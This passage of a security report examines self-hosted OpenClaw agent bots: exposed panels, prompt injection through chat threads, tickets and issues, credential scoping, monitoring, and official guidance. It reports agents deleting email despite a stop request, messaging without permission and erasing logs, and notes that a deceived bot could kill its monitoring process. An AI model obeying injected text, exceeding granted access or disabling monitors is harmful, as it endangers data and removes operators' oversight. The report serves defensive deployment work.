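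An old version number also doesn't prove that an attack would work. Techzine reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed all the vulnerabilities SecurityScorecard highlighted, so a scanner could mark every earlier version as vulnerable. But exploiting CVE-2026-25253, which the same release fixed, requires an operator to open a hostile link, so a stranger couldn't do it just by connecting to the panel. Xu and colleagues explicitly note that running a version of Ollama older than the fix doesn't establish whether an attacker can exploit that particular server.

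Most of the hosts in the March data also had SSH open, about half ran web servers, and thousands had database services. Even if an operator closes port 18789, which removes the gateway from the count, an attacker who gets in through one of these other services may still reach the bot's files.

### Probes and break-ins

Attackers look for these panels. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers try, on OpenClaw's default port. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the language model and connected to the WebSocket. They tried to bypass authentication, to make the gateway use an older version of its protocol, and to run commands directly. Every function they called exists in OpenClaw's code, so they had probably read it.

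Other monitoring shows steady interest, but it is unclear how much of it concerns OpenClaw. On 31 March, GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, saw 9,993 addresses scanning port 18789 and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port. Between 10 March and 13 April, a honeypot at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, recorded 52 requests that matched a search for several AI names, including Claude and OpenAI. The most came on 3 April. Because the search was so broad, some of the visitors may have been looking for something other than OpenClaw.

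The evidence that criminals took over bots through the panel is much weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, and SiliconANGLE took this as a sign that some environments had already been compromised. That may be true, but a link between an address and a breach doesn't show that the bot was involved. Hosting companies reuse addresses, so the breach could have happened to a previous customer.

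Claw Times describes an advertisement for access to a chief executive's computer. The seller mentioned that the executive was actively using OpenClaw, whose plain-text files would have been valuable to a buyer. Nothing in the account suggests that the seller got in through the control panel.

The University of Toronto found no confirmed widespread exploitation of CVE-2026-25253 as of 4 February, only a day or two after its disclosure. The clearest documented takeover of an exposed panel is still the one in MITRE's investigation, and a researcher carried it out. Some attacks may have gone unreported, because an intruder with the gateway's token has the same rights as the operator and their commands can look like ordinary work.

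### How slowly old versions disappear

Fixes for the gateway usually came quickly, but many operators didn't install them. When SecurityScorecard published its findings on 9 February, 11 days after version 2026.1.29 came out, only a minority of exposed systems ran the latest release. Some people were still installing old versions. Cruz expected the number of Moltbot instances to fall after the project changed its name on 30 January, but it kept rising, and he couldn't explain why. The old versions were especially concerning because they could run without authentication.

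No comparable study has followed OpenClaw for a year, but Xu and colleagues did this for Ollama, which people also install on cheap cloud servers. They picked five security fixes and checked what happened to the addresses that ran older versions:

- Between 0.43% and 2.90% upgraded while staying at the same address.
- Between 30% and 65% disappeared.
- For each fix, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with a version that was already out of date.

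Roughly 4 to 29 of every 1,000 outdated servers visibly upgraded. The true share of operators who updated may be higher, because moving to a new server with a newer version would count as one server disappearing and another appearing, rather than as an upgrade.

After Ollama fixed a flaw that could expose access tokens, the share of servers running an older version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers went offline and new ones started with current software. The share of outdated OpenClaw gateways could fall the same way even if operators who keep their bots running for months haven't installed the fixes.

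## How operators misjudge their exposure

An operator can install every update and still be wrong about who can influence the bot and what it can reach. These mistakes usually start from something true. ValetVet's guide to an assistant that runs on the user's own computer contains several of them. It assures readers that their data stays on that computer, that nobody has access without their permission, and that they can stop the assistant at any time.

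Each of the six beliefs below is true only if a further condition holds, which an operator can usually check in a few minutes.

### "Only our team can use it"

An allowlist stops a stranger's message from starting a job only if it contains the right people and covers every place where the bot accepts messages. Even then, people outside the list can influence a job if the bot reads what they write.

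The list of people allowed to message a bot can be longer than its operator thinks. As of May 2026, OpenClaw had separate lists for direct messages and channels. It also combined the direct-message list in the configuration with pairing approvals, which it stored in another file. An operator who read only the configuration would have missed a contractor approved through pairing.

A colleague who isn't on the list can test it by mentioning the bot in the channel and then sending it a direct message. Under the default settings, the bot should ignore the mention and answer the direct message with only a pairing code.

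A second test shows whether other people's text reaches the model. The colleague posts an invented word in a thread, and a permitted engineer asks the bot there what the word was. If the bot answers correctly, the model has read text from someone who isn't permitted to instruct the bot. If it doesn't, the result is less certain, because the gateway may have loaded only part of the thread.

### "It listens only locally"

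This is true of a new, ordinary OpenClaw installation, but it stays true only while no proxy, tunnel or published Docker port passes outside traffic to the gateway.

People also overestimate their exposure. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who believed that OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default, and repeats the claim as fact. Like a similar claim from SecurityScorecard, it doesn't fit an ordinary installation.

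The quickest test is to turn off a phone's Wi-Fi and use its browser to open the server's public address on port 18789, and then any web address the team uses for the control panel. If a login page appears, the panel is exposed, even if the password is strong.

Scanning all the server's ports from another network is more thorough. According to OpenClaw, only SSH and the reverse proxy should respond in most setups. The scan won't find a tunnel with its own web address, so the operator should also check which tunnel programs are running on the server.

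### "It runs in a container"

The operator needs to know which part of the bot runs in a container, because putting the whole gateway in one leaves the bot's commands and tokens together in the same container.

An operator can also configure a container without using it. OpenClaw's audit command checks for installations that have detailed Docker settings but have the sandbox switched off. Operators can mistake the workspace for a sandbox too. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes it as the folder where the bot starts, "not a hard sandbox".

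To check whether the bot's commands can read files outside the workspace, the operator can put an invented word in a harmless file there and ask the bot to run a command that prints the file. The request should come from Slack because another session may follow different rules. If the bot returns the word, its commands can read that part of the host.

If the file is out of reach, the operator can ask for only the names of the files in the gateway's configuration folder. If `openclaw.json` is among them, the commands can probably read the gateway's settings and any tokens stored there.

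### "The model will refuse"

Current models refuse many attacks, but a handful of refusals proves little. Suppose a model follows 3% of the malicious instructions it reads. If an operator tries ten independent attacks, the chance that the model refuses all of them is:

0.97^10 ≈ 74%

An operator would need to see the bot refuse 99 test attacks in a row to establish with 95% confidence that it complies with less than 3% of such attacks, and 598 in a row to establish that it complies with less than 0.5%. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks as good as the operator's own.

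A rule that software enforces is much faster to test. A permitted engineer can request a harmless command that the policy should block, such as one that prints the date. The operator then checks the transcript for a tool call that the gateway refused. If the model declined before making a tool call, the rule hasn't been tested. OpenClaw's default settings include no software-enforced rule for ordinary commands on the host.

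OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who may talk to the bot, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. It describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

### "Self-hosting keeps our data inside"

OpenClaw keeps its sessions, memory and settings on the operator's machine, but outside services still receive whatever the bot sends them. Running a local model keeps the prompts on the machine too, yet messages in Slack still pass through Slack's servers. A team that uses the bot through Slack would therefore be wrong to think that self-hosting keeps all its data on its own machine.

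Some descriptions of OpenClaw leave out ways it sends data to outside servers. Apidog, for example, states that "Nothing goes to external servers by default" while describing a setup with a local model. By default, OpenClaw sends a daily update check to the OpenClaw Foundation. According to OpenClaw, the check includes the software version, operating system and processor type, but no prompts or messages, and operators can turn it off. Optional features can also send data to other organizations. For instance, if a user turns on voice mode, OpenClaw may send text to the speech company ElevenLabs.

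An operator can check whether the model provider receives the bot's requests by sending the bot a message and seeing whether usage rises on the provider's usage page, which may take a few minutes to update. The operator should then list every other connected service and what each one receives. Jin and colleagues conclude that the privacy of a self-hosted agent depends largely on deployment choices, such as which tools, plugins and data sources the operator enables.

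### "We can stop it from chat"

A message telling the bot to stop may work if the model reads it in time and follows it. But it may fail, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting her email did. OpenClaw's May 2026 emergency instructions start with ending the gateway process or, if the Mac app manages the gateway, closing the app. This requires access to the machine, which most of the ten engineers may not have.

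Something may also go wrong when nobody is in the chat. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Scheduled jobs don't depend on a conversation either, and they presumably resume when someone restarts the gateway.

A team can test whether anyone besides the installer can stop its bot by having the bot run a harmless job that writes the time to a file every few seconds. The tester, who should not be the installer, tells the bot to stop, checks whether the file is still growing, then ends the gateway process and checks again. If the file keeps growing, the job is running as a separate program and someone has to end that too. If the tester can't log in to the machine, only the installer can stop the bot.

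### The hypothetical team's exposure

To estimate its exposure, the hypothetical company needs to know who can give the bot orders, who can write text that the model will read, and what the bot's commands can access.

If the sender checks work, only ten engineers can give the bot orders. If the context includes the channel's history, up to 45 people can write text that the model reads. If the bot also reads public issues (bug reports and requests on a site such as GitHub), so can anyone who can post one. All of these people can reach the same 30 repositories and staging database through the bot, because it uses the same account and credentials for every job.

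The table starts with a bot that reads only the channel, then changes one setting at a time:

| Change | Can give orders | Can put text before the model | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45 | 30 repositories and the database |
| The operator lists the channel but no users | 45 | 45 | 30 repositories and the database |
| Context visibility changes to `allowlist` | 10 | 10 | 30 repositories and the database |
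| The bot starts reading public issues | 10 | Anyone who can post an issue | 30 repositories and the database |
| The GitHub token covers only 12 repositories | 10 | 45 | 12 repositories and the database |
| The operator removes the database password | 10 | 45 | 30 repositories |

The 45 doesn't include the authors of outside text that members paste in or monitoring apps post.

More generally, let W₁ to Wₙ be the groups of people who can write to each source the bot reads. The people who can put text in front of the model are:

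W = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ

W is always at least as large as the largest group. If the bot reads public issues, restricting the chat history to the ten engineers therefore doesn't reduce W much, because the other 35 members can still post issues like anyone else. The operator has closed one route but may overestimate how much safer the bot is.

The counts show which part of the problem each change affects. Only the changes in the last two rows reduce what an attacker could reach, and they do so whether the attacker is an engineer, a guest or a stranger. The counts don't measure how likely an attack is. Forty-five colleagues and guests aren't necessarily 4.5 times as dangerous as ten engineers, and most people who can post a public issue will never try to attack the bot.

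### A careful person with a private bot

The same estimate is much smaller for one careful person who keeps OpenClaw's default settings. Only that person can give the bot orders, and the default loopback address, gateway token and pairing help keep other people out. If the bot has no rights beyond the owner's, the B ∩ S problem also disappears. Warnings based on shared channels or exposed panels don't apply to this person.

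Some risk remains if the bot reads web pages or email, because strangers can write those. ValetVet's guide says that the user approves every external action, but that wouldn't be true under OpenClaw's default settings, which let commands run on the host without approval.

A personal laptop may hold more than a dedicated server, including family photos and years of saved logins. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues ran OpenClaw on Lightsail, Amazon's server-rental service, to keep it away from their files. Someone who does this, connects few accounts and gives the bot mostly their own material can reasonably consider the risk small until they invite the bot into a team channel.

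### Why the mistakes happen

OpenClaw was designed for one user, and some choices that are sensible for one user don't suit a team. As of May 2026, OpenClaw put all direct messages in one session by default, so that the assistant could remember a conversation across devices. On a team, one engineer's private question could end up in the context for another's request. Command-line setup avoided this by choosing separate sessions unless the operator had already set something else, so two teams running the same version could have had different session settings. The documentation states the single-user assumption. Teams may misjudge their exposure because they overlook this assumption, but that is an inference.

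Operators also add access gradually. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw, and found that users kept expanding what the agent could reach. One planned to give it a phone number and a debit card. This finding comes from a close reading of a small sample of excerpts, so it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is. Akhond and colleagues quote another user who connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then reported that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

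Operators who add connections gradually probably misjudge their exposure because they consider each connection separately, while the risk depends on how the connections combine. A bot that reads three sources and can act on two systems has 3 × 2 = 6 possible routes from outside text to damage. Connecting an email account adds one source to read and one system to act on, which doubles the number of routes to 4 × 3 = 12.

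Even an operator who understood the original setup can be wrong after an update. By May 2026, for example, the `allowInsecureAuth` workaround applied only to local connections and no longer removed the pairing checks. OpenClaw's audit also checks for operators who still assume that commands run in the sandbox by default, which is no longer true. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) recommend rechecking security settings after every upgrade in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*.

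Many warnings reach only the person who installs the bot. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, a setup guide for OpenClaw, opens with a clear warning to use an isolated machine and dedicated accounts, and never to put the dashboard on the public internet without authentication. An engineer who later comes across the bot in Slack has no reason to read that guide. OpenClaw's audit can give warnings after installation, but only if somebody runs it.

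Users can also mistake later warnings for faults. One person in Ma and colleagues' data wanted to stop the repeated permission prompts on a Mac Mini and assumed they had set it up wrong. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step.

The person who understands the setup may leave while the bot's tokens continue to work. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey about AI agents in companies, found that only 21% of organisations reported a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. The survey didn't single out self-hosted chat bots, which may well be retired less reliably because a retirement process can't cover a bot that the company never recorded.

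### What operators know about their own bots

The same survey found that 68% of organisations were highly confident in their view of the agents they ran, while 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half reported both. This suggests overconfidence, although a company may have good reason to feel more confident after finding its unknown agents.

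The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) overstated its survey result when it announced that 82% of organisations "have unknown AI agents running". The survey question was about agents they had already discovered. The survey drew 418 responses in January 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Token Security paid for it and helped write the questions. Token Security sells software for finding such agents, so it benefits from a high number.

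Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were allowed to do. The wording may explain the difference from the 68%, since claiming good visibility in general is easier than answering three specific questions. Okta also sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting poor visibility.

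Teleport, which sells access-control software, had Eleven Market Research interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025 for *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Among organisations that were confident in their AI deployment, 72% reported a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence didn't necessarily cause the incidents, since confident companies may use AI more or be better at noticing problems.

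Seventy percent of respondents also said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Those companies knew about the excess access, at least in general terms, but had granted it anyway. Only 7% of respondents didn't know how often AI changed their infrastructure without human review.

Even an operator who reads every log entry may not know what the bot did, because they may be unable to tell its actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* takes its title finding from a separate survey with 228 responses, paid for by the identity-software company Aembit.

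All these figures are self-reports about AI systems in general. None of the surveys checked respondents' answers against the settings, permissions or logs of a particular bot, which would have measured misjudgment directly.

Research on ordinary users doesn't fill this gap. Zheng and colleagues' paper on non-technical users contains practical advice but no user data, and it leaves testing whether people follow the advice to future work. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students completed five tasks with OpenClaw in sessions of about 45 minutes. The researchers had configured the agent and filled its folders with invented documents, so the study is about trust in an agent rather than how well people know their own installations.

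Reddit posts provide evidence closer to real operators, but they don't show how accurate those operators' beliefs are. In Ma and colleagues' data, 71.9% of posts were mainly about whether the agent worked, what it could do by itself or what it cost. The remaining 28.1% covered access to data, human review and ease of use. But some users clearly understood the danger. Exposure to risk was the most common consequence mentioned in posts about the agent's reach, and users mostly described access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered.

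Akhond and colleagues studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. They assigned 521 labels for types of weakness, of which 35.3% concerned access and only 3.5% monitoring. Inadequate logging may be more common than these reports indicate, because people post about problems they have noticed, and an operator without logs may never notice one.

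## Deployment designs that limit the damage

Suppose text in a customer's ticket has given an attacker full control of the hypothetical company's bot. Rules in the prompt no longer help, but the operator can still limit the damage. The table lists eight measures, roughly in order of how much they limit it at that point. Removing access comes first because the bot can't use a password it can't reach. Logs and a shutdown route come last because they only help after something has gone wrong.

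| Measure | What it still stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway per trust boundary | Access to other teams' files and tokens | Everything inside the team's own boundary | More installations to update |
| Dedicated machine and account | Access to an engineer's files, SSH keys and saved logins | Whatever the operator puts on the machine | The bot can't use tools set up on an engineer's laptop |
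| Narrow, read-only, short-lived credentials outside the bot's reach | Most changes, and later use of a stolen key | Copying data during the job | Jobs that need wider access have to wait for it |
| A list of permitted outbound destinations | Uploads to the attacker's server | Leaks through permitted services | The bot can't open most web pages |
| A new environment for each task | Poisoned memory and planted programs that would affect later jobs | Harm during the job, and changes in outside services | Start-up time, and no memory of earlier work |
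| Human review before merging | Harmful code that the reviewer notices | Harm that doesn't need a merge | The reviewer's time |
| Logs the bot can't alter | Hiding the evidence | The harm itself | Storage, and somebody to read the logs |
| A shutdown route outside chat | Further commands | Use of data and keys already stolen | Unfinished work, and somebody on call |

### Removing access

Splitting one bot into several limits the damage only if the bots stay separate. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises running several agents with narrow roles instead of one that does everything. The hypothetical company could let one bot read customers' tickets and another change code. The ticket bot would then have no access to repositories, so an attacker who tricked it could not use it to copy them. But if the coding bot reads the ticket bot's summaries,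 a summary can contain the attacker's instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other agencies co-wrote, therefore recommends strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. An engineer could read each summary before the coding bot does, though this would take up some of the time the bot was supposed to save.

A dedicated machine also needs its own network segment. IMDA warns that containers and virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough by themselves. The reason it gives, a shared kernel, applies only to containers, because a virtual machine has its own kernel. But a virtual machine can still connect to the company's build server unless the operator blocks the connection.

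Operators can limit a credential in several ways, and each solves a different problem. For the company's GitHub token, which can currently change all 30 repositories, the effects would be:

| Limit on the token | What a deceived bot can still do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Copy all 30 repositories |
| Expires after an hour | Copy or change all 30 within the hour |
| Stays in a proxy outside the bot's environment | Copy or change all 30 through the proxy, but not give the token to anyone |
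| Covers one repository | Copy or change that repository |

With all four limits, the attacker has up to an hour to copy one repository. Restricting the token to one repository reduces theft the most, because copying code takes minutes and needs no write access. However, the bot may then be unable to fix a bug that involves two repositories. A bot with a read-only token also can't publish its own fix, so a separate program would have to collect its changes and submit them for review.

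The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when the job ends. It also recommends that software check an agent's permissions at every action, because a permission checked only at startup can keep working after the operator withdraws it. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* suggests placing credentials outside the boundary around the agent.

### Restricting where data can go

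If the staging database contains copies of customer records, the bot may need to read some of them to diagnose a bug. A list of approved outbound destinations can stop the bot from uploading the records to an address the attacker chose, but it doesn't stop the bot from reading them.

IMDA recommends a proxy over a simple firewall list, because a proxy can also inspect requests, limit their number and record them. It advises operators to test the restriction by trying something it forbids, because other network settings can leave a policy unenforced without anyone noticing.

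Data can still leave through the services on the allowlist. A list that allows GitHub allows an attacker's repositories there as well as the company's. The bot also needs Slack, and according to OpenClaw, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages to other conversations and even other chat services. Data from a private engineering thread could therefore go to a Telegram chat if the gateway is connected to both services. A setting restricts messages to the current service or conversation, and most team bots have little reason to leave it off.

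### Keeping changes from lasting

Running each task in a new environment removes whatever an attacker left in the old one. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises operators to reinstall regularly and to rebuild immediately after anything suspicious happens, because an attacker may have changed the bot's configuration without leaving recognisable malware.

Backups can expose credentials or restore an attacker's changes. Microsoft notes that a copy of the workspace folder excludes OpenClaw's credentials, while a copy of the whole `.openclaw` folder includes them. But the workspace also contains the bot's memory and standing instructions, so a backup made after a successful injection can restore the injection. The operator needs to use a copy from before the attack or read the files before restoring them.

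Rebuilding the virtual machine doesn't undo changes made outside it. If the bot added a new login at GitHub, for example, that login would still exist after the rebuild. IMDA advises checking external storage, memory and online services after a compromise.

Human review protects the product's code as long as the bot can't merge its own changes. But many build servers test a proposed change before anyone has reviewed it, so a harmful test could read the server's passwords. A company can have the server wait for approval, which delays the results, or run such tests without access to those passwords, which limits what the tests can cover.

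### Logs and shutdown

The joint guidance describes an agent with permission to install software updates across a company. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its account can delete logs. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

IMDA says OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder by default, where a restart can erase them, and recommends a permanent folder. Logs there survive a restart, but a command with the right permissions can still edit them. Copying each entry to another machine as it is written protects the entries already copied. The copies may contain passwords from the bot's output, so the second machine needs protection too.

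Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends a shutdown switch that suspends the agent's identity and ends its processes. The hypothetical company would need both, because a thief could keep using the GitHub token after the virtual machine stops, and the bot could keep querying the staging database after the company revokes the token.

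At least two people should be able to stop the machine from the cloud provider's console and revoke the Slack tokens, GitHub token, model key and database password. IMDA says the bot must have no access to these shutdown controls, the outbound network rules or the logging. An unnecessary shutdown may lose an afternoon's work, but that risk is worth taking to be able to act before anyone knows exactly what happened.

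### Archestra's bug-fixing bot

Archestra, whose software connects AI agents to companies' internal tools, combines several of these measures in a bot it uses internally. *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🩀 in Slack* (Orlando, 2026) follows one request through the bot.

Mark, an engineer, noticed that users couldn't type a new message while the company's chat app was shortening a long conversation. He posted one line and a screenshot in Slack, with a crab emoji to call the bot. A controller created a virtual machine in Google's cloud and started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it. About three minutes after the post, the bot replied with instructions for connecting to the machine. The agent read the Slack thread, including the screenshot, and wrote a fix. Several models reviewed the change, and the agent fixed the valid problems they found or explained why it hadn't. It then recorded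 a video of the fix. Mark watched it and wrote "Ship it" and then "Promote", and the bot published the change from a private copy of the repository to the public one.

Harder questions, such as why the test deployment is slow, require more access. The agent has read-only tools for Archestra's staging cluster, Slack messages, call recordings and product analytics, and these tools use the credentials of the person who requested the job. A deceived agent therefore can't use them to change the cluster or to see more than that person could.

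The agent can still copy what it reads, and it also has web access and pushes code to GitHub. Orlando recognises that this combination is dangerous on an unattended machine. If the agent put a customer's name in a commit message, the note attached to a code change, nobody would catch it. The prompt tells the agent never to name a customer, but he doesn't consider a prompt a reliable control.

Archestra therefore uses OpenAPPA, an open-source program that checks each tool call against the kind of data the session has already read:

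1. A session starts without restrictions.
2. Once it reads from an internal tool, OpenAPPA marks the whole session as internal.
3. An internal session can't publish to a public destination without an authorised review.

The agent begins by reading a Slack thread, so nearly every session presumably becomes internal in its first minutes. The rule is therefore broad, and even a harmless public message needs a review. It is also robust, because it doesn't require OpenAPPA to detect whether a particular sentence is confidential.

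OpenAPPA still has to recognise what each command does. A script checks which cluster a command reads from, and a language model classifies calls that the company hasn't labelled by hand. An attacker could try to disguise a command from both. OpenAPPA also runs locally, and Orlando doesn't explain what prevents an agent with shell access from tampering with it. If the agent could switch it off, OpenAPPA would fail IMDA's requirement that controls like this stay out of the agent's reach.

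Orlando describes OpenAPPA as a preview that the company is testing on its own jobs to see how well the rules work, and he gives no count of blocked or missed leaks. A person decides whether to publish the code, but a video shows only whether the feature works, so someone would have to review the change itself to notice a name that OpenAPPA missed in a commit message. The account is good evidence that a small team can build such a system and find it useful for small, well-described bugs, but it doesn't show how well the system withstands an attack.

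### Whose authority the bot should use

Archestra's internal tools use the permissions of the person making the request, while the hypothetical team's bot has one identity for everybody. A third option is to give each channel its own credentials.

Suppose the shared identity covers all 30 repositories and the channel's credentials cover 12. The junior engineer may open four of those 12 herself, and a senior colleague may open all 30. The table shows how many repositories a job can reach, depending on who requests it:

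| Authority the bot uses | Junior engineer asks | Senior engineer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service identity | 30 | 30 |
| The requester's own credentials | 4 | 30 |
| The channel's credentials | 12 | 12 |
| Only what both the channel and the requester may reach | 4 | 12 |

If the bot uses the requester's credentials, the junior engineer gains no new access. But an attacker who manipulates the bot through a poisoned ticket can reach everything the requester can, so administrators have good reason not to give such a bot tickets. If the bot uses the channel's credentials, the damage is limited to 12 repositories no matter who makes the request, but the junior engineer gains access to eight that she couldn't open herself.

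*Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) argues against having an agent use the requester's credentials. Agents increasingly run scheduled jobs after the person who set them up has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager direct the same agent in one thread, no single person's permissions are right for the whole job. Giving scheduled jobs a separate, narrower identity partly solves the first problem. The second is harder because software would have to decide whose permissions apply each time somebody adds to the thread.

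The design in the last row of the table avoids the main weakness of each approach, but it requires the most work because the software must link every chat account to an account in each connected service and check both sets of rights before every action.

### Claude Tag's channel identities

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, is a well-documented example of channel credentials, although it is hosted by Anthropic rather than self-hosted. It is now in public beta. An administrator sets up accounts for Claude in the connected tools and chooses which channels can use them. According to Anthropic's June article, each private channel gets its own identity, and the public channels in a workspace share one.

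Anthropic's *Agent identity* describes a design in which Claude runs in a separate sandbox for each thread and the administrator's credentials stay outside it. When a command contacts another service, a proxy checks the destination and adds the credential if the rules allow it. The default rules permit a list of package registries and developer sites, so an administrator who wants no outside connections has to choose a stricter setting.

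Everyone who can direct Claude in a Slack channel uses the same credentials. The main consequence, as Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) explains, is that the channel's membership becomes a form of access control. Tenable is a security company that discussed the design with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that a member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager triggering a deployment rollback they couldn't run themselves.

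Tenable says that for services such as Google Drive, Claude reuses the login of the administrator who made the connection. Anthropic describes separate service accounts, and its *Add connections* says that a connector gives Claude "its own credential". Both descriptions may be accurate if an administrator can connect Drive with either a personal or a service account. In that case, connecting with a personal login could give people in the channel access to the administrator's documents. A company can check which account Claude uses by having it open a file and then finding the account name in Drive's log.

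The second point has changed since July. Tenable wrote that users couldn't bring their own privileges to a shared channel, which matched Anthropic's documentation at the time. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* now says that Claude can use a requester's own connected tools in a channel after the requester approves. Other members can't use those tools, but they can read whatever Claude posts. The requester can review every result before Claude posts it, and an automatic check looks for sensitive content, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will catch everything. Administrators can manage individual connectors but can't switch the feature off for a whole organisation.

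This doesn't fix the junior engineer's problem, because personal connectors add her access to the channel's instead of limiting the channel's access to what she may see. Anthropic confirms that Claude can still summarise a document for someone whose account can't open it. In June, the company announced plans for a check that would require both the channel and the requester to have permission, as in the last row of the table.

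Until a product has that check, Anthropic's most useful advice is that administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may access. The same article recommends "generous access from the start", which is hard to reconcile with that limit unless everyone in the channel already has generous access. An OpenClaw team that wants channel credentials needs a separate gateway for each channel, because everyone who uses a gateway shares its trust boundary.

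### What tests of defences have measured

Software that monitors the bot for attacks is the most thoroughly measured kind of defence here, but it only helps against attacks it detects. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with three parts: security rules in the bot's context, a plugin that monitors the bot and checks its settings, and a second agent, called the Watcher, that follows the session and can pause it until a person confirms.

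The researchers wrote 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories: prompt injection, leaked credentials, extra privileges, dangerous commands, configuration changes, insecure settings and malicious skills. They ran OpenClaw with the model GLM-5, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper successfully defended against 85% to 90% of the attacks in every category, or 123 of the 140 overall. Seven other open-source tools defended against 45% to 70% in the categories they covered, and none covered more than three.

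Each category had only 20 attacks, so the percentages are uncertain. Eighteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The comparison also lacks a run with OpenClaw and GLM-5 alone, so it doesn't show how many attacks the model would have refused without help. That could be a large share, since the models stopped most of the blocked attacks in the earlier test of an approval layer.

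Nobody revised the fixed list of attacks after seeing how ClawKeeper responded, so the 85% to 90% result doesn't predict how it would perform against a determined attacker. In a separate experiment, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it learned from 100 new cases, but the attackers didn't adapt to it. The earlier test of the security-oriented agent SeClaw has the same limitation, because it used attacks chosen for working against OpenClaw rather than attacks designed to defeat SeClaw.

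Liu and colleagues argue that a deceived bot can't disable the Watcher because it runs as a separate process. But if both run on the same machine under the same account, the bot could presumably stop the Watcher with a shell command. Hosting the Watcher on another server would prevent that, but the contents of the bot's sessions would then have to go there too.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports something closer to a containment test. The company confirmed that Claude's sandbox held no credentials and that shell commands and web requests couldn't reach unapproved destinations. Claude also refused injections in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents. The network result is more useful for planning because the block should work the same way even after an injection succeeds. The refusals show only that Pluto's attempts failed. In adaptive testing, the attacker would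 revise each attack until it worked or they ran out of ideas, which trying several delivery routes doesn't necessarily involve.

### What official guidance recommends

Microsoft published its advice on OpenClaw in February 2026. On 1 May, the US agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance, which covers AI agents in general and also has authors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. IMDA's case study followed on 14 May.

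| | Microsoft | Joint guidance | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable use | Evaluation with non-sensitive data | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Nothing mission-critical |
| Where it runs | A dedicated virtual machine or separate computer | Separate, restricted environments | A dedicated device or separate cloud machine |
| Credentials | Dedicated accounts, with regular rotation | Expire when the job ends | A proxy adds them to each request |
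| Human approval | For installing skills | For costly or irreversible actions | For costly or irreversible actions |
| After a compromise | Rebuild the machine | Return to a known good version | Rebuild, and check connected services |

Microsoft calls OpenClaw "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and considers ordinary work computers unsuitable for running it. At a minimum, Microsoft calls for isolation, dedicated credentials, regular checks of the bot's memory, backups and a plan to rebuild. Companies that already have such bots should start by finding them and checking which identities they use and what text can influence them.

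The joint guidance recommends expanding an agent's access one stage at a time, after the previous stage has worked well. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. If the hypothetical team mostly wants to rerun the login test from Slack, a short script can do that with one fixed command, which the text of a ticket can't change.

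IMDA gives the most specific technical advice, but it understates OpenClaw's access controls. OpenClaw can restrict who can message it and which tools they can use. IMDA says OpenClaw doesn't natively support detailed permissions for individual users, and suggests controlling who can post in the channel instead.

All three would rule out the hypothetical bot as it stands, because it has a long-lived token for 30 repositories and the staging database may contain customer records. The company would have to remove any customer records and narrow the token's access before the bot's work could count as low-risk and non-sensitive.

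### Banning bots or supplying an approved one

The best argument for a ban is that a coding bot needs dangerous access to be useful, and few companies can manage that access well. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* describes OpenClaw as a research project that is safe only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Sophos expects even organisations with deep AI and security experience to struggle with the configuration. Microsoft similarly concludes that the right decision for most environments "may be not to deploy it". A company that can't keep eight measures working every week may be safer without the bot, and a ban is simple to explain.

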